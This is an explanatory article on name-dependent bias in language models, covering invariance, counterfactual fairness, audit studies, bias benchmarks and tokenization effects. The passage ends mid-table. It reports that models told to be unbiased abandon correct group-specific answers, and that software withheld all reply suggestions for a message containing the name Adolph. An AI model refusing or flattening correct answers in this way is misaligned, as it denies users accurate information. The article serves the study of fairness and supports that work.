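# Name-Dependent Bias in Language Models: How It Arises, How It Is Tested and How It Can Be Reduced

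## What does it mean for an answer not to depend on a name?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots run on such models, which employers use to sort applications, teachers to mark work and programmers to write code. Name-dependent bias is a change in a model's answer caused by a name alone, in a task where the name is irrelevant. The bias is emergent, meaning that it arises in training, from text people wrote for other purposes, without anyone programming or intending it.

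A name swap replaces one name in a prompt (the text that a user gives a model) with another and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, an employer might give a model Emily Walsh's résumé and ask whether to interview her, then change the name to Lakisha Washington throughout and ask again. Names can also be swapped in a school math problem, such as "Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 more. How many does he have?" The answer is 7 whether the name is Roger or Jamal.

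The arithmetic problem has a correct answer, so a mistake is visible even without swapping the names. The hiring question usually has no answer that everybody would accept, so a "no" to Lakisha Washington may be a defensible judgement of the résumé. It takes a "yes" to Emily Walsh on the same résumé to show that the name or chance affected the decision.

Two prompts that differ only in a name, or in another cue to who the person is, form a counterfactual pair. Researchers often change more than the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote female and male versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. One applicant appears as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and again as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were on average $899 higher for the male versions.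 This gap reflects the combined effect of changing the name, title, pronouns and descriptive words. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptive words, the name, title and pronouns together accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, in cases where they had a detectable effect.

### From a prompt to an answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and that an algorithm picks them by how often they occur. A common name is therefore often a single token, while a rare name is often split into several.

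The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which three tokens could follow "The dog chased". The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", which at T = 1 give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At T = 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks "cat".

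A hiring question with a one-word answer has a definite probability of "yes", which some systems let a researcher read directly. Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) contrasts this mode with answering in a single token. Each randomly drawn token can change the direction of the reasoning, so the probability of the final answer has no simple formula. A researcher has to estimate it by giving the model the same prompt many times.

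Sampling varies a model's answers deliberately, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the scores themselves also often fluctuate by accident between identical requests, partly because providers process many users' requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, so that scores differ slightly even at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this hardly affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but considerably affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. A slight influence of the name therefore matters most for an applicant whom the model would invite about half the time, but the answer for that applicant may also change when the name stays the same.

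After its first training, a language model only continues text. Given an instruction, it may add a second instruction instead of following the first. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which makes it follow instructions and prefer certain answers. Barolo describes two steps. The model first trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses. People then rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any response by how much people would like it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. (Some newer methods learn directly from the rankings, without a reward model.) Both post-training steps change the probabilities of the model's answers, so both can strengthen or weaken a dependence on names, whether or not developers intend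 it.

### Three strengths of invariance

Invariance is the property that a name swap leaves the answer, or the probabilities of the possible answers, unchanged. Write x(n) for a prompt that contains the name n, and f(x) for the most probable answer to the prompt x. A modest requirement is that every name gets the same answer:

f(x(n)) = f(x(m)) for all names n and m

A more demanding one covers the whole probability distribution:

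P(y | x(n)) = P(y | x(m)) for all names n and m and every answer y

Suppose a model answers "yes" to an interview with probability 0.95 for Emily Walsh and 0.55 for Lakisha Washington. It meets the modest requirement, because the more likely answer is the same for both, but fails the demanding one, because the probabilities differ. At temperature zero, both women get an interview. At temperature one, Emily Walsh is rejected in about 5 runs out of 100 and Lakisha Washington in about 45. An employer who tests the system at temperature zero and then uses it at temperature one will not see this difference during testing.

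Much of the research asks for something else again, equality between groups. It works with group-associated names, that is, names borne mostly by people of one gender, ethnicity, age group or nationality. For two lists A and B of such names the requirement is:

mean of P(yes | x(n)) over the names n in A = mean of P(yes | x(m)) over the names m in B

The signed gap is the left side minus the right side. It is zero if every name has the same distribution, but it can also be zero when the distributions differ. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.8 for Emily, 0.4 for Anne, and 0.6 for both Lakisha and Ebony. Each pair averages 0.6, so the signed gap is zero. Yet changing the name from Emily to Anne halves the chance of an interview and changes the most probable answer from "yes" to "no". Differences can also cancel across prompts. If a model favours women's names by 0.2 for a nursing post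 and men's names by 0.2 for a warehouse post, the signed gap over the two is zero, even though the model treats men's and women's names differently for each post. Group averages are the natural measure of whether a system disadvantages a population, but they are less reassuring to an applicant, who applies under one name for one post.

These formulas suit answers that a researcher can list in advance. Free text is harder because two responses can give the same advice in different words. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore relaxes the demand for equal distributions. It lets H(Y) stand for what matters in a response Y (its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone) and requires that H(Y) have approximately the same distribution for both prompts of a counterfactual pair. This is the right idea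 for a chatbot, but nobody has a general procedure for extracting H(Y) from arbitrary text, so Demir and colleagues use a reward model's scores instead.

All versions of invariance concern what a model does with a name, so a model can meet them even if it has learned to associate the name with a particular group. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess the schooling of people with Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. When the models had to divide 100 points of probability among the possible backgrounds, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more points on high status for the elite surnames than for common ones. Yet when it scored otherwise identical candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, the elite surnames made practically no difference. Across all eight models, the strength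 of the association did not reliably predict the effect on decisions. That correlation is imprecise with only eight models, but Gemini's results show that a model can hold a stereotype and still give invariant answers.

### Answers that have to contain the name

Now let the employer ask for a letter that invites the applicant to the interview. Invariance would be absurd here: if the letter stayed the same after the swap, Lakisha Washington would receive a letter addressed to Emily Walsh. What one wants is equivariance, the property that a name swap changes the output only by making the same swap in it. Let s be the operation that exchanges the two names throughout a text, and M(x) the model's output for the prompt x. Then:

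M(s(x)) = s(M(x))

For a model that samples its output, the corresponding condition is P(s(y) | s(x)) = P(y | x) for every text y. A model violates this condition if its letters greet each applicant by the correct name but praise one for her warmth and the other for her technical skill. If the output contains neither name, s leaves it unchanged, so equivariance reduces to invariance. This applies to the answer "7" in the arithmetic problem, but not to a full sentence saying how many balls Roger has.

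Logicians and programmers have long relied on this property. The expressions λx.x + 1 and λy.y + 1 both denote the function that adds one to its argument, so the choice of letter is arbitrary. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) state the requirement for a language model in the form above: if symbols in the input swap names, the prediction must stay the same except for the same swap. They call this invariance, as is common in this literature, although the output does change.

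The operation s is less tidy in ordinary language than in logic. If a man's name replaces a woman's, "she" has to become "he", and in many languages adjectives change as well. Demir and colleagues use fixed rules that swap the demographic words in a response, adjust the grammar and leave the rest of the text alone. But once pronouns change along with the name, the two prompts are a counterfactual pair, not a pure name swap, and any difference between the answers may be due to the pronouns.

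### Changing a word and changing a person

The word "counterfactual" comes from an older discussion about fair prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Let A be the group, X the other observed facts about the person and Ŷ(a) the prediction that would result if the group were a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′:

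P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides refer to the same person, with the facts x and the actual group a. To compute the right-hand side, we need a causal model, which is a set of equations describing which facts cause which others, together with unobserved background factors U. We first infer from the known facts what U must be like for this person. We then set the group to a′ in the equations, recompute everything that depends on the group, and use the results to recompute the prediction.

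Changing a person's group differs from changing a word in a text at the third step. Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a simple numerical version, let U be a driver's aggressiveness, let A be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and let X = U + A be how much the driver likes red cars. A member of the group with U = 2 then has X = 3.

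If an insurer sets the premium by X alone, changing the entry for ethnicity on the application form doesn't change the premium, so the rule passes a word-swap test. It is still unfair in the counterfactual sense, because the same driver, born outside the group, would have had X = 2 and a lower premium. A rule that uses X − A is counterfactually fair, because the result is 2 whether the driver was born in the group or outside it. But it fails the word-swap test, because changing only the entry on the form from 1 to 0, with X still at 3, raises the result from 2 to 3.

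A name swap in a hiring prompt changes only the name. It keeps the school, address and employment gaps the same, even where group membership may have shaped them, so a model that passes may still disadvantage a group through those other facts. But the researcher needs no theory of how group membership shapes a life, which is a considerable advantage because such theories are open to dispute. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), anyone who applies counterfactual fairness must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge whether one is close to the actual world. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) describes counterfactual fairness as requiring that the protected attribute not cause the prediction for any particular individual, other things being equal. The dispute is over which things should be held equal. When Demir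 and colleagues apply the definition to language models, they hold everything equal except the demographic expression, using two prompts with the same template and otherwise identical content.

### From employers to software

The method is older than language models. Economists and sociologists send employers fictitious applications that differ in a signal of identity, and count the replies. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They took distinctively White and distinctively African-American first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that respondents did not associate with the expected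 race. They then assigned the names to résumés at random. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. The economists cautioned that they had assigned names, not race, and that many African-Americans do not have such a distinctive name. The same caution applies equally to tests of language models.

Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending over 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with distinctively white names, and a distinctively Black name lowered that rate by 2.1 percentage points. There was no significant average difference between men and women, but the gender gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Some companies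 favoured men and others women, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average, as they did with the nursing and warehouse posts.

Kline and colleagues could not detect that any first name did better than another within the same combination of race and sex. Employers seem to have responded to the group a name suggests rather than to the name itself. A language model might respond to the name itself because, as Işık and Li point out, every token has its own learned representation. Models are easier to test, however. An employer who received the same résumé under twenty names would notice, so field experiments can compare only averages over many applications. If a model starts each conversation afresh, researchers can give it the same résumé under any number of names, as often as they like, and so measure the stricter forms of invariance.

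The other half of the method comes from software engineering. In metamorphic testing, a programmer who does not know the correct output for an input checks how the output responds when the input changes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a collection of tests called CheckList. Their invariance test changes a text in a way that should not affect the result, and counts any change in the result as a failure. They replaced one person's name with another (Sharon with Erin, for instance) in messages from airline customers and ran five systems that classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. The failure rate was 2.4% for Microsoft's commercial service and 15.1% for Google's, and the other three systems fell within that range.

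CheckList also includes a test in which the name should matter. Two systems classified pairs of Quora questions as duplicates or non-duplicates. Replacing a name with the same new name in both questions should not change the result, but it did in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases. If the name is replaced in only one question, so that one is about Donald Trump and the other about John Green, the two are no longer duplicates. The systems failed this test in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. A system that ignored names would pass every case of the first test but fail the second on every pair it had classified as duplicates.

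## Which tasks should ignore names?

Few people would dispute that a model has to distinguish Donald Trump from John Green, but for many chatbot requests it is harder to decide whether the name should matter. Before anyone can test or train a model for invariance, someone has to decide which answers may change with the person.

### Same answer, different answer, or either

Demir and colleagues made this decision for 2,582 counterfactual pairs. Their prompts differ in a word for race (black or white) or gender (female or male), not in a name. Each pair has one of three labels:

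| Label | What the two answers should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same advice, with the same depth, tone and assumed ability | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | Differ, because a correct answer needs the information | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either differ or stay the same | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

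A pair is dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answers must list different people, if the attribute changes a health or other risk, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. Even in a dependent pair, only the content of the answers may differ. Answers that offer women more reassurance or men more technical detail get at most 1 point out of 4 for tone.

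OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a written policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. Under this policy, positively framed requests count as invariant by default. To label a request dependent, the model must cite the specific content that would differ. Underdetermined requests count as agnostic.

Demir and colleagues admit that the labels encode "contestable normative claims", and they plan to release only the prompt pairs, without the scoring rules. Some of their examples are hard to classify. They treat gift recommendations as agnostic, but they treat the question of which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old boy or girl would enjoy as invariant. Both are about what a person might like, and it's hard to see why gender may inform one answer and not the other.

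A name is also weaker evidence of gender than the words in these prompts. A prompt that describes a patient as female gives information relevant to a diagnosis. If the prompt gives only the name Andrea, the patient's gender is a guess, and the model can request it or cover both possibilities. Some pairs that are dependent when the prompt states the gender would therefore be agnostic or invariant if only a name suggested it.

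### When equal treatment is the mistake

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. It found that 32 count any difference between groups as a fault, so they can't test tasks where the correct answer depends on the group. The paper adds eight new benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer singles out one group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the other half.

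Four of the sets concern facts, including American law. In one question, a clothing store bans employees from wearing headgear, and the model must say which item the store might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four sets rest on value judgements, which the researchers spell out. One is based on the assumption that affirmative action is needed to correct for past discrimination, so the correct answer favours a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, a well-paid occupation in which they are underrepresented.

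Let A be the number of questions in which the model correctly picks out a group, and W the number in which it picks out a group although equal treatment is correct. The two scores are:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that picks the right group whenever a difference is called for, but also picks a group on every other question, scores 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. Guessing results in a score of one third on both.

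Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on popular earlier benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had higher contextual awareness, but not higher difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case. When told this, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither".

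A newer model still has this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on the four value-based sets. Its difference awareness was 77% on affirmative action, 40% on cultural appropriation, 27% on offensive phrases and 17% on harmful assumptions about people. When the researchers had it answer again, in most cases after a reminder to avoid bias or stereotypes, its affirmative action score fell to an average of 25%.

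Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They therefore had each model decide whether group membership mattered before it answered. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on all four sets, reaching 90% on affirmative action. But on that topic, the extra step made the model differentiate more often without making it better at telling when to do so. It judged that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when the correct share was half. Its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, which implies that its accuracy on the equal-treatment questions fell from about 44% to 14%.

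Training can also raise accuracy. *DART* (2026) reports an increase from 39.0% to 68.8% for the small model Llama-3-8B, but warns that such gains can come with more harmful explanations.

These scores depend heavily on the prompt, at least for small models. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B's difference awareness on offensive phrases ranged from 1.5% to 44.4% across 22 versions of the prompt. Someone who opposes affirmative action will reject part of the answer key, so Wang and colleagues invite users to choose the question sets that fit their own values. Most of the questions also state the groups outright. They show that ignoring a known difference can be a mistake, but not that a model should infer the difference from a name.

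### Hard cases

Pronouns are the most common reason to infer gender from a name. Suppose a message reports that Kalen got promoted, and an email program suggests the reply "I'm so happy for him!" For *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues asked people in the United States to judge such suggestions. In the part of the study on names, 39.3% of the judges said that software should never infer gender from a name. One judge changed "him" to "them", while another objected to "them" in a similar reply as bad grammar. For Michael and Jennifer, however, judges preferred the conventional pronoun about as often as they did for words like Mom and Dad. A reply without a pronoun, such as "Great news!", avoids the problem. When a translation requires a choice of gender, the software can let the user choose. Wang and colleagues point to the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", for which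 Google's translation service has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

Translation usually calls for equivariance, since most personal names stay as they are. But in some languages, other words must also match the person's gender. In Italian, "Andrea is tired" becomes "Andrea è stanco" for a man and "Andrea è stanca" for a woman. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, so a sensible guess about gender depends on where the person comes from.

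Equivariance is also wrong when the question is about the name itself. Siobhan is pronounced roughly "shi-VAWN" and Niamh "NEEV", but an equivariant model that gave the right answer for Siobhan would also give "shi-VAWN" for Niamh. Answers about naming customs also depend on the name, since the family name comes first in Kim Min-jun and last in Emily Walsh. But if Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington asks how Korean names work, both should get the same explanation, because their own names aren't part of the question.

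A famous name refers to a particular person, and a model should get the facts about that person right. All 82 pairs that Demir and colleagues built from database entries on public figures are dependent. But an accountant named Michael Jordan should gain no advantage from the name when applying for a job. Software can also react to a notorious name when it is irrelevant to the message. Lucy and colleagues found that including the name Adolph in a message could prevent software from suggesting any replies.

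In code, the right behaviour depends on what the programmer wants to know. Take this Python function:

`def average(values): return sum(values)`

Suppose a function named `average` adds up a list of numbers but doesn't divide by how many there are. Given 2 and 4, it returns 6, and it would do so under any other name. But whether the function contains a mistake depends on its name. The code is wrong for a function named `average` and would be correct for one named `total`. A descriptive name is evidence of what the programmer intended, so a good reviewer uses it, while anyone working out what the program does has to ignore it.

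### May a name count because it predicts something?

In the legitimate cases above, the name identifies someone, is itself the topic or records an intention. An employer's model might use it in another way, as a clue to what an applicant is like. The argument for allowing this runs as follows:

1. An employer may choose the applicants who are most likely to do well.
2. To estimate who they are, the employer may use any information that improves the prediction.
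3. Names indicate group membership, and groups differ on average in how well they do, even among applicants with the same résumé.
4. A name therefore improves the prediction, and the employer may use it.

Economists call this practice statistical discrimination. It requires no hostility, but its effects can be severe. Suppose that, among applicants with a certain résumé, 60% of group A and 50% of group B would stay in the job for a year. Suppose also that group A makes up 90% of the applicants with one name and 10% of those with another, and that the rest belong to group B. The predicted probability of staying is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59 for the first name and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51 for the second. An employer who interviews everyone above 0.55 would interview all the applicants with the first name and none with the second, although 51% of those rejected would have stayed.

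Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and a language model's associations are poor evidence for it because they come from training text, not from records of how this employer's staff fared. Any such records may partly reflect earlier discrimination. One of Lucy and colleagues' judges made the related point that a name's ethnic origin does not show that its bearer grew up with that background.

Suppose, though, that premise 3 is true in some case. The principle of individual fairness then challenges premise 2. It requires similar people to receive similar decisions:

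|P(yes | i) − P(yes | j)| ≤ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) measures how much applicants i and j differ in ways that matter for the job. If two people have the same résumé, d is zero, and the probabilities must be equal. A defender of premise 2 can answer that the difference between 0.59 and 0.51 matters for the job and belongs in d. The formula cannot settle this because somebody has to choose d. The better reply is the moral one that, although judging applicants by their degrees also relies on averages, an applicant can earn a degree and learn something useful by doing so. Parents usually choose a person's name, and if many employers use the same model, the same people lose out every time they apply.

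Discrimination law often rejects premise 2 even when the prediction is accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women live longer on average. The law allows some exceptions. In one of Wang and colleagues' legal questions, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. But such exceptions concern the applicant's actual religion, and asking about it would be more reliable than inferring it from a surname.

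Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the prohibition to names in 2026. Logan reports in *German court* that Humaira Waseem applied for flats near Frankfurt in 2022 and received only rejections. When she resubmitted the same documents under the surnames Schneider, Schmidt or Speiss, she got an invitation to a viewing. According to The African Courier, the court held that rejecting an applicant solely because of a foreign-sounding name is discrimination based on ethnic origin. The estate agent has to pay her 3,000 euros.

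### Can a name swap change race alone?

Waseem's test resembles a common way of defining discrimination. In the American case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the court asked whether the employer would have treated a worker of another race the same way, all else being equal. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites the court's test to support a causal theory of discrimination. Experiments with fictitious applications use the same idea, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) says they are widely considered the gold standard for detecting discrimination.

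In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that the idea wrongly treats race like a drug in a clinical trial, which researchers give to one of two otherwise identical people. She argues that social meanings and practices make race what it is, so it can't be changed while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Earlier critics had mostly objected that nobody can change a person's race in this way. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) likewise calls the idea of switching race on and off without affecting a person's other characteristics incompatible with a modern understanding of race.

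Changing only the name on a résumé can also change what a reader infers from the rest of the text. For example, a degree from Howard University, which is historically Black, may look ordinary on Lakisha Washington's résumé but surprising on Emily Walsh's.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an act. Identifying discrimination therefore requires an account of what the social categories are and a moral theory of what is fair, in addition to finding a cause. The pairs used by Demir and colleagues illustrate this. Answers may differ between black and white users asking for cooking instructions, and between requests for female and male filmmakers, but measuring these differences does not show which of them is wrong.

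Researchers often avoid the problem by studying perceived race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), most researchers in causal inference define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate it with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their race. Changing the name on a résumé can change the race an employer perceives, though not the applicant's actual race. This approach suits language models because a model given a résumé has only the text as evidence. The Howard problem remains, however, and a name can suggest a person's class or age as well as race.

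If the objection holds, the name swap still supports a more modest conclusion. When two prompts differ only in a name, and the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the name caused the difference. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of race. According to Lucy and colleagues, such studies measure how a system responds to features of language, rather than to social groups. That is enough for the arithmetic problem, because nothing could justify a different sum for Jamal. For a hiring decision, we also need the norm that the name should not count. The swap then shows that the model wronged Lakisha Washington, whatever race turns out to be. To call this racial discrimination, we must also explain what names like hers mean to people and why the disadvantage is unjust.

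In Waseem's case, the norm came from a statute. BUG's *ethnic discrimination*, an overview of German cases, explains that identical enquiries sent under different names can establish a plausible case of discrimination if those with foreign-sounding names systematically fail where those with German names succeed. The gap in success rates measures only the effect of those names on those enquiries, so calling it "the effect of race" claims too much.

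## How does a name come to affect a model's answer?

A language model learns from its training text which surnames sound foreign, even if no sentence in that text is about names. The words that surrounded a name in training can affect the model's answer, as can how often the name occurred and how the software splits it into tokens. The model may also infer a person's gender, age or ethnicity from the name and respond to that. It can also develop a preference during a task among names for which it had no prior associations.

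### Associations in the training text

A model's first training adjusts it to make the token that actually came next in a text more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty:

penalty = −log P(actual next token)

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences beginning "Jennifer works as a" and 1,000 beginning "Michael works as a". The next word is "nurse" in 60 of the Jennifer sentences and 10 of the Michael sentences. The average penalty is lowest if the model gives "nurse" a probability of 6% after Jennifer's name and 1% after Michael's. Giving it 3.5% for both names would predict the text less well. Training therefore produces the association whether the sentences reflect real employment, writers' stereotypes or television characters.

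A real model stores what it has learned in one large set of numbers rather than in such counts. It uses those numbers for every prompt, so an association learned from novels and biographies can influence its answer to a prompt that resembles neither. The association is useful when someone wants to continue a story about Jennifer, but it is a fault when an employer asks about two résumés that are identical except for the name. Reinforcement learning in post-training can amplify this fault.

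Some first names also evoke a particular person. According to *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023), Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2020 that language models treat first names differently because of prominent people who have them. For example, if most of the Donalds in the training text are Donald Trump, sentences about him may affect what a model predicts about a plumber called Donald.

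An and Rudinger used multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the characters' names should rarely or never matter. They generated wrong answers containing a particular word and counted how often these misled BERT, an early language model from Google. When the character was called Nichelle, 183 of 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" misled BERT. They repeated this for hundreds of words, which gave each name a profile showing how often wrong answers containing each word misled the model. A simple rule then guessed which of two groups a name came from by comparing its profile with the average profile of each group. For most pairs of groups, the rule was right almost every time. It would have been right about half the time if BERT had treated all names alike.

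BERT had received extra training on questions of this kind, which might have caused the bias. An and Rudinger therefore enlarged the extra training set sixteenfold with copies of the questions, choosing names so that every group appeared equally often. The groups could still be distinguished by their profiles. They concluded that BERT had acquired most of the bias during its initial training on ordinary text.

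### Common and rare names

Names that differ in their associations often differ in frequency too, and frequency can affect how a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides a name. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily, which may stay whole, and Emilee, which may be split into "Emi" and "lee". A model starts its computation from a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. If a name is a single token, training adjusts its vector whenever the name occurs, so the vector can specialise in that name. Pieces such as "Emi" and "lee" can also occur in other words, so the model has to infer from their combination that they form a name.

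An and Rudinger collected 5,748 first names from American voter files and found that white people's names and men's names were more likely to be single tokens in BERT. A model that seems to respond to race might therefore be responding to the number of tokens. To separate these effects, the researchers selected 686 names that let them vary race, gender or token count while holding the other two constant.

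Each of the three made a difference. BERT's profiles perfectly separated Black women's names from white women's names when all of them were single tokens. They also separated Black women's single-token names from their three-token names. However, single-token names of Asian men and Asian women were indistinguishable. The results were weaker for two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which split names differently. For example, Nancy is one token in BERT but two in the others, "N" and "ancy".

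In a much larger study of current models' tokenizers, Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names per tokenizer ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Cohere's Aya model family.

The researchers then looked at 7,469 of the more common names, for which the register gave a clear association with a group. Of the names associated with white men, 64.8% were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Differences in length and number of bearers explain part of this gap. But after adjusting for both, the odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times as high for Black people's names as for white people's, and 3.36 times as high for men's names as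 for women's.

To test whether this difference extends beyond the vocabulary, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B), and the other was two or three tokens in each. The paired names were associated with the same gender and ethnicity and were similar in length, number of bearers and strength of association. The researchers gave the models prompts about people with these names who were applying for a fellowship, a job or a loan, or undergoing a medical assessment.

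The researchers did not wait for the answer. A model computes its activations (the numbers it works with while processing a text) in successive stages called layers, and their method, NameTrace, reads them partway through:

1. Take the activations at a chosen middle layer and convert them into probabilities for a fixed list of adjectives, such as "excellent", "promising" and "lacking".
2. Look up each adjective's value v in SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. The researchers scale the values to run from −5 to 5.
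3. Turn the value into a weight w = p × v. For fellowships, jobs and loans, p is 1. For the medical assessment, which measures concern about the patient, p is −1, so that the negative word "worried" gets a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one.
4. Multiply each adjective's probability by its weight and add up the results.

The score for a name n is therefore:

S(n) = Σₐ P(a | n) × w(a)

For a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. Suppose the list contained only these three words, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 for the single-token name. The score would be 0.30 × 5.00 + 0.50 × 0.94 − 0.20 × 3.13 = 1.34. If the other name had probabilities of 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22, its score would be 1.18. Moving two percentage points of probability from "excellent" to "lacking" lowers the score by 0.16.

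Nayeem and Rafiei measured gaps of about this size or smaller. They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers, and tested the other half. Single-token names scored higher by an average of 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for jobs, 0.059 for medical concern and 0.051 for loans. The gap was positive in all eight combinations of gender and ethnicity. A higher medical score means that words like "worried" and "ill" were more probable, so a single-token name is not always an advantage.

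Most of the average came from Qwen, whose gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366. Llama's gaps were at most 0.026, and Ministral's loan gap was negative. By the end of the computation, the fellowship gap had shrunk, the gaps for jobs and medical concern had reversed, and only the loan gap was still positive. The number of tokens therefore predicts something about the model's intermediate computation, but not whether the final answer will be better or worse for an applicant.

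Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that tokenization alone causes the gaps. They matched the names by the number of bearers in Florida, but they could not see how often, or alongside which words, each name occurred in the training text. If two names are equally common in Florida but one also belongs to the hero of a famous series of novels, that name occurs in far more text. It could therefore have its own token, and the model could also have learned more about it, so a gap would appear even if the number of tokens had no effect. Post-training can also weaken or redirect the gap without any change to the tokenizer. A cleaner test would be to train the same model twice on the same text, once with a vocabulary that keeps a name whole and once with a vocabulary that splits it.

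### Gender, age and ethnicity as directions

A name that was rare in a model's training data can still affect its answer if the model detects what kind of name it is. Researchers often treat the activations at one step of the computation, a list of thousands of numbers, as the coordinates of a point in space. An attribute such as gender may then correspond to a direction in that space, so that women's names tend to lie further along it than men's names.

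Two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Let the gender direction be (0.6, 0.8) and the age direction (0.8, −0.6). To find how far a name lies along a direction, we multiply the matching coordinates and add the results. If Jennifer's activations are (1.4, 0.2), her position on the gender direction is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1. Jennifer and Michael were popular names for American babies in the 1980s, and Ava and Liam in the 2010s:

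| Name | Activations | Position on gender direction | Position on age direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Ava | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | −1 |
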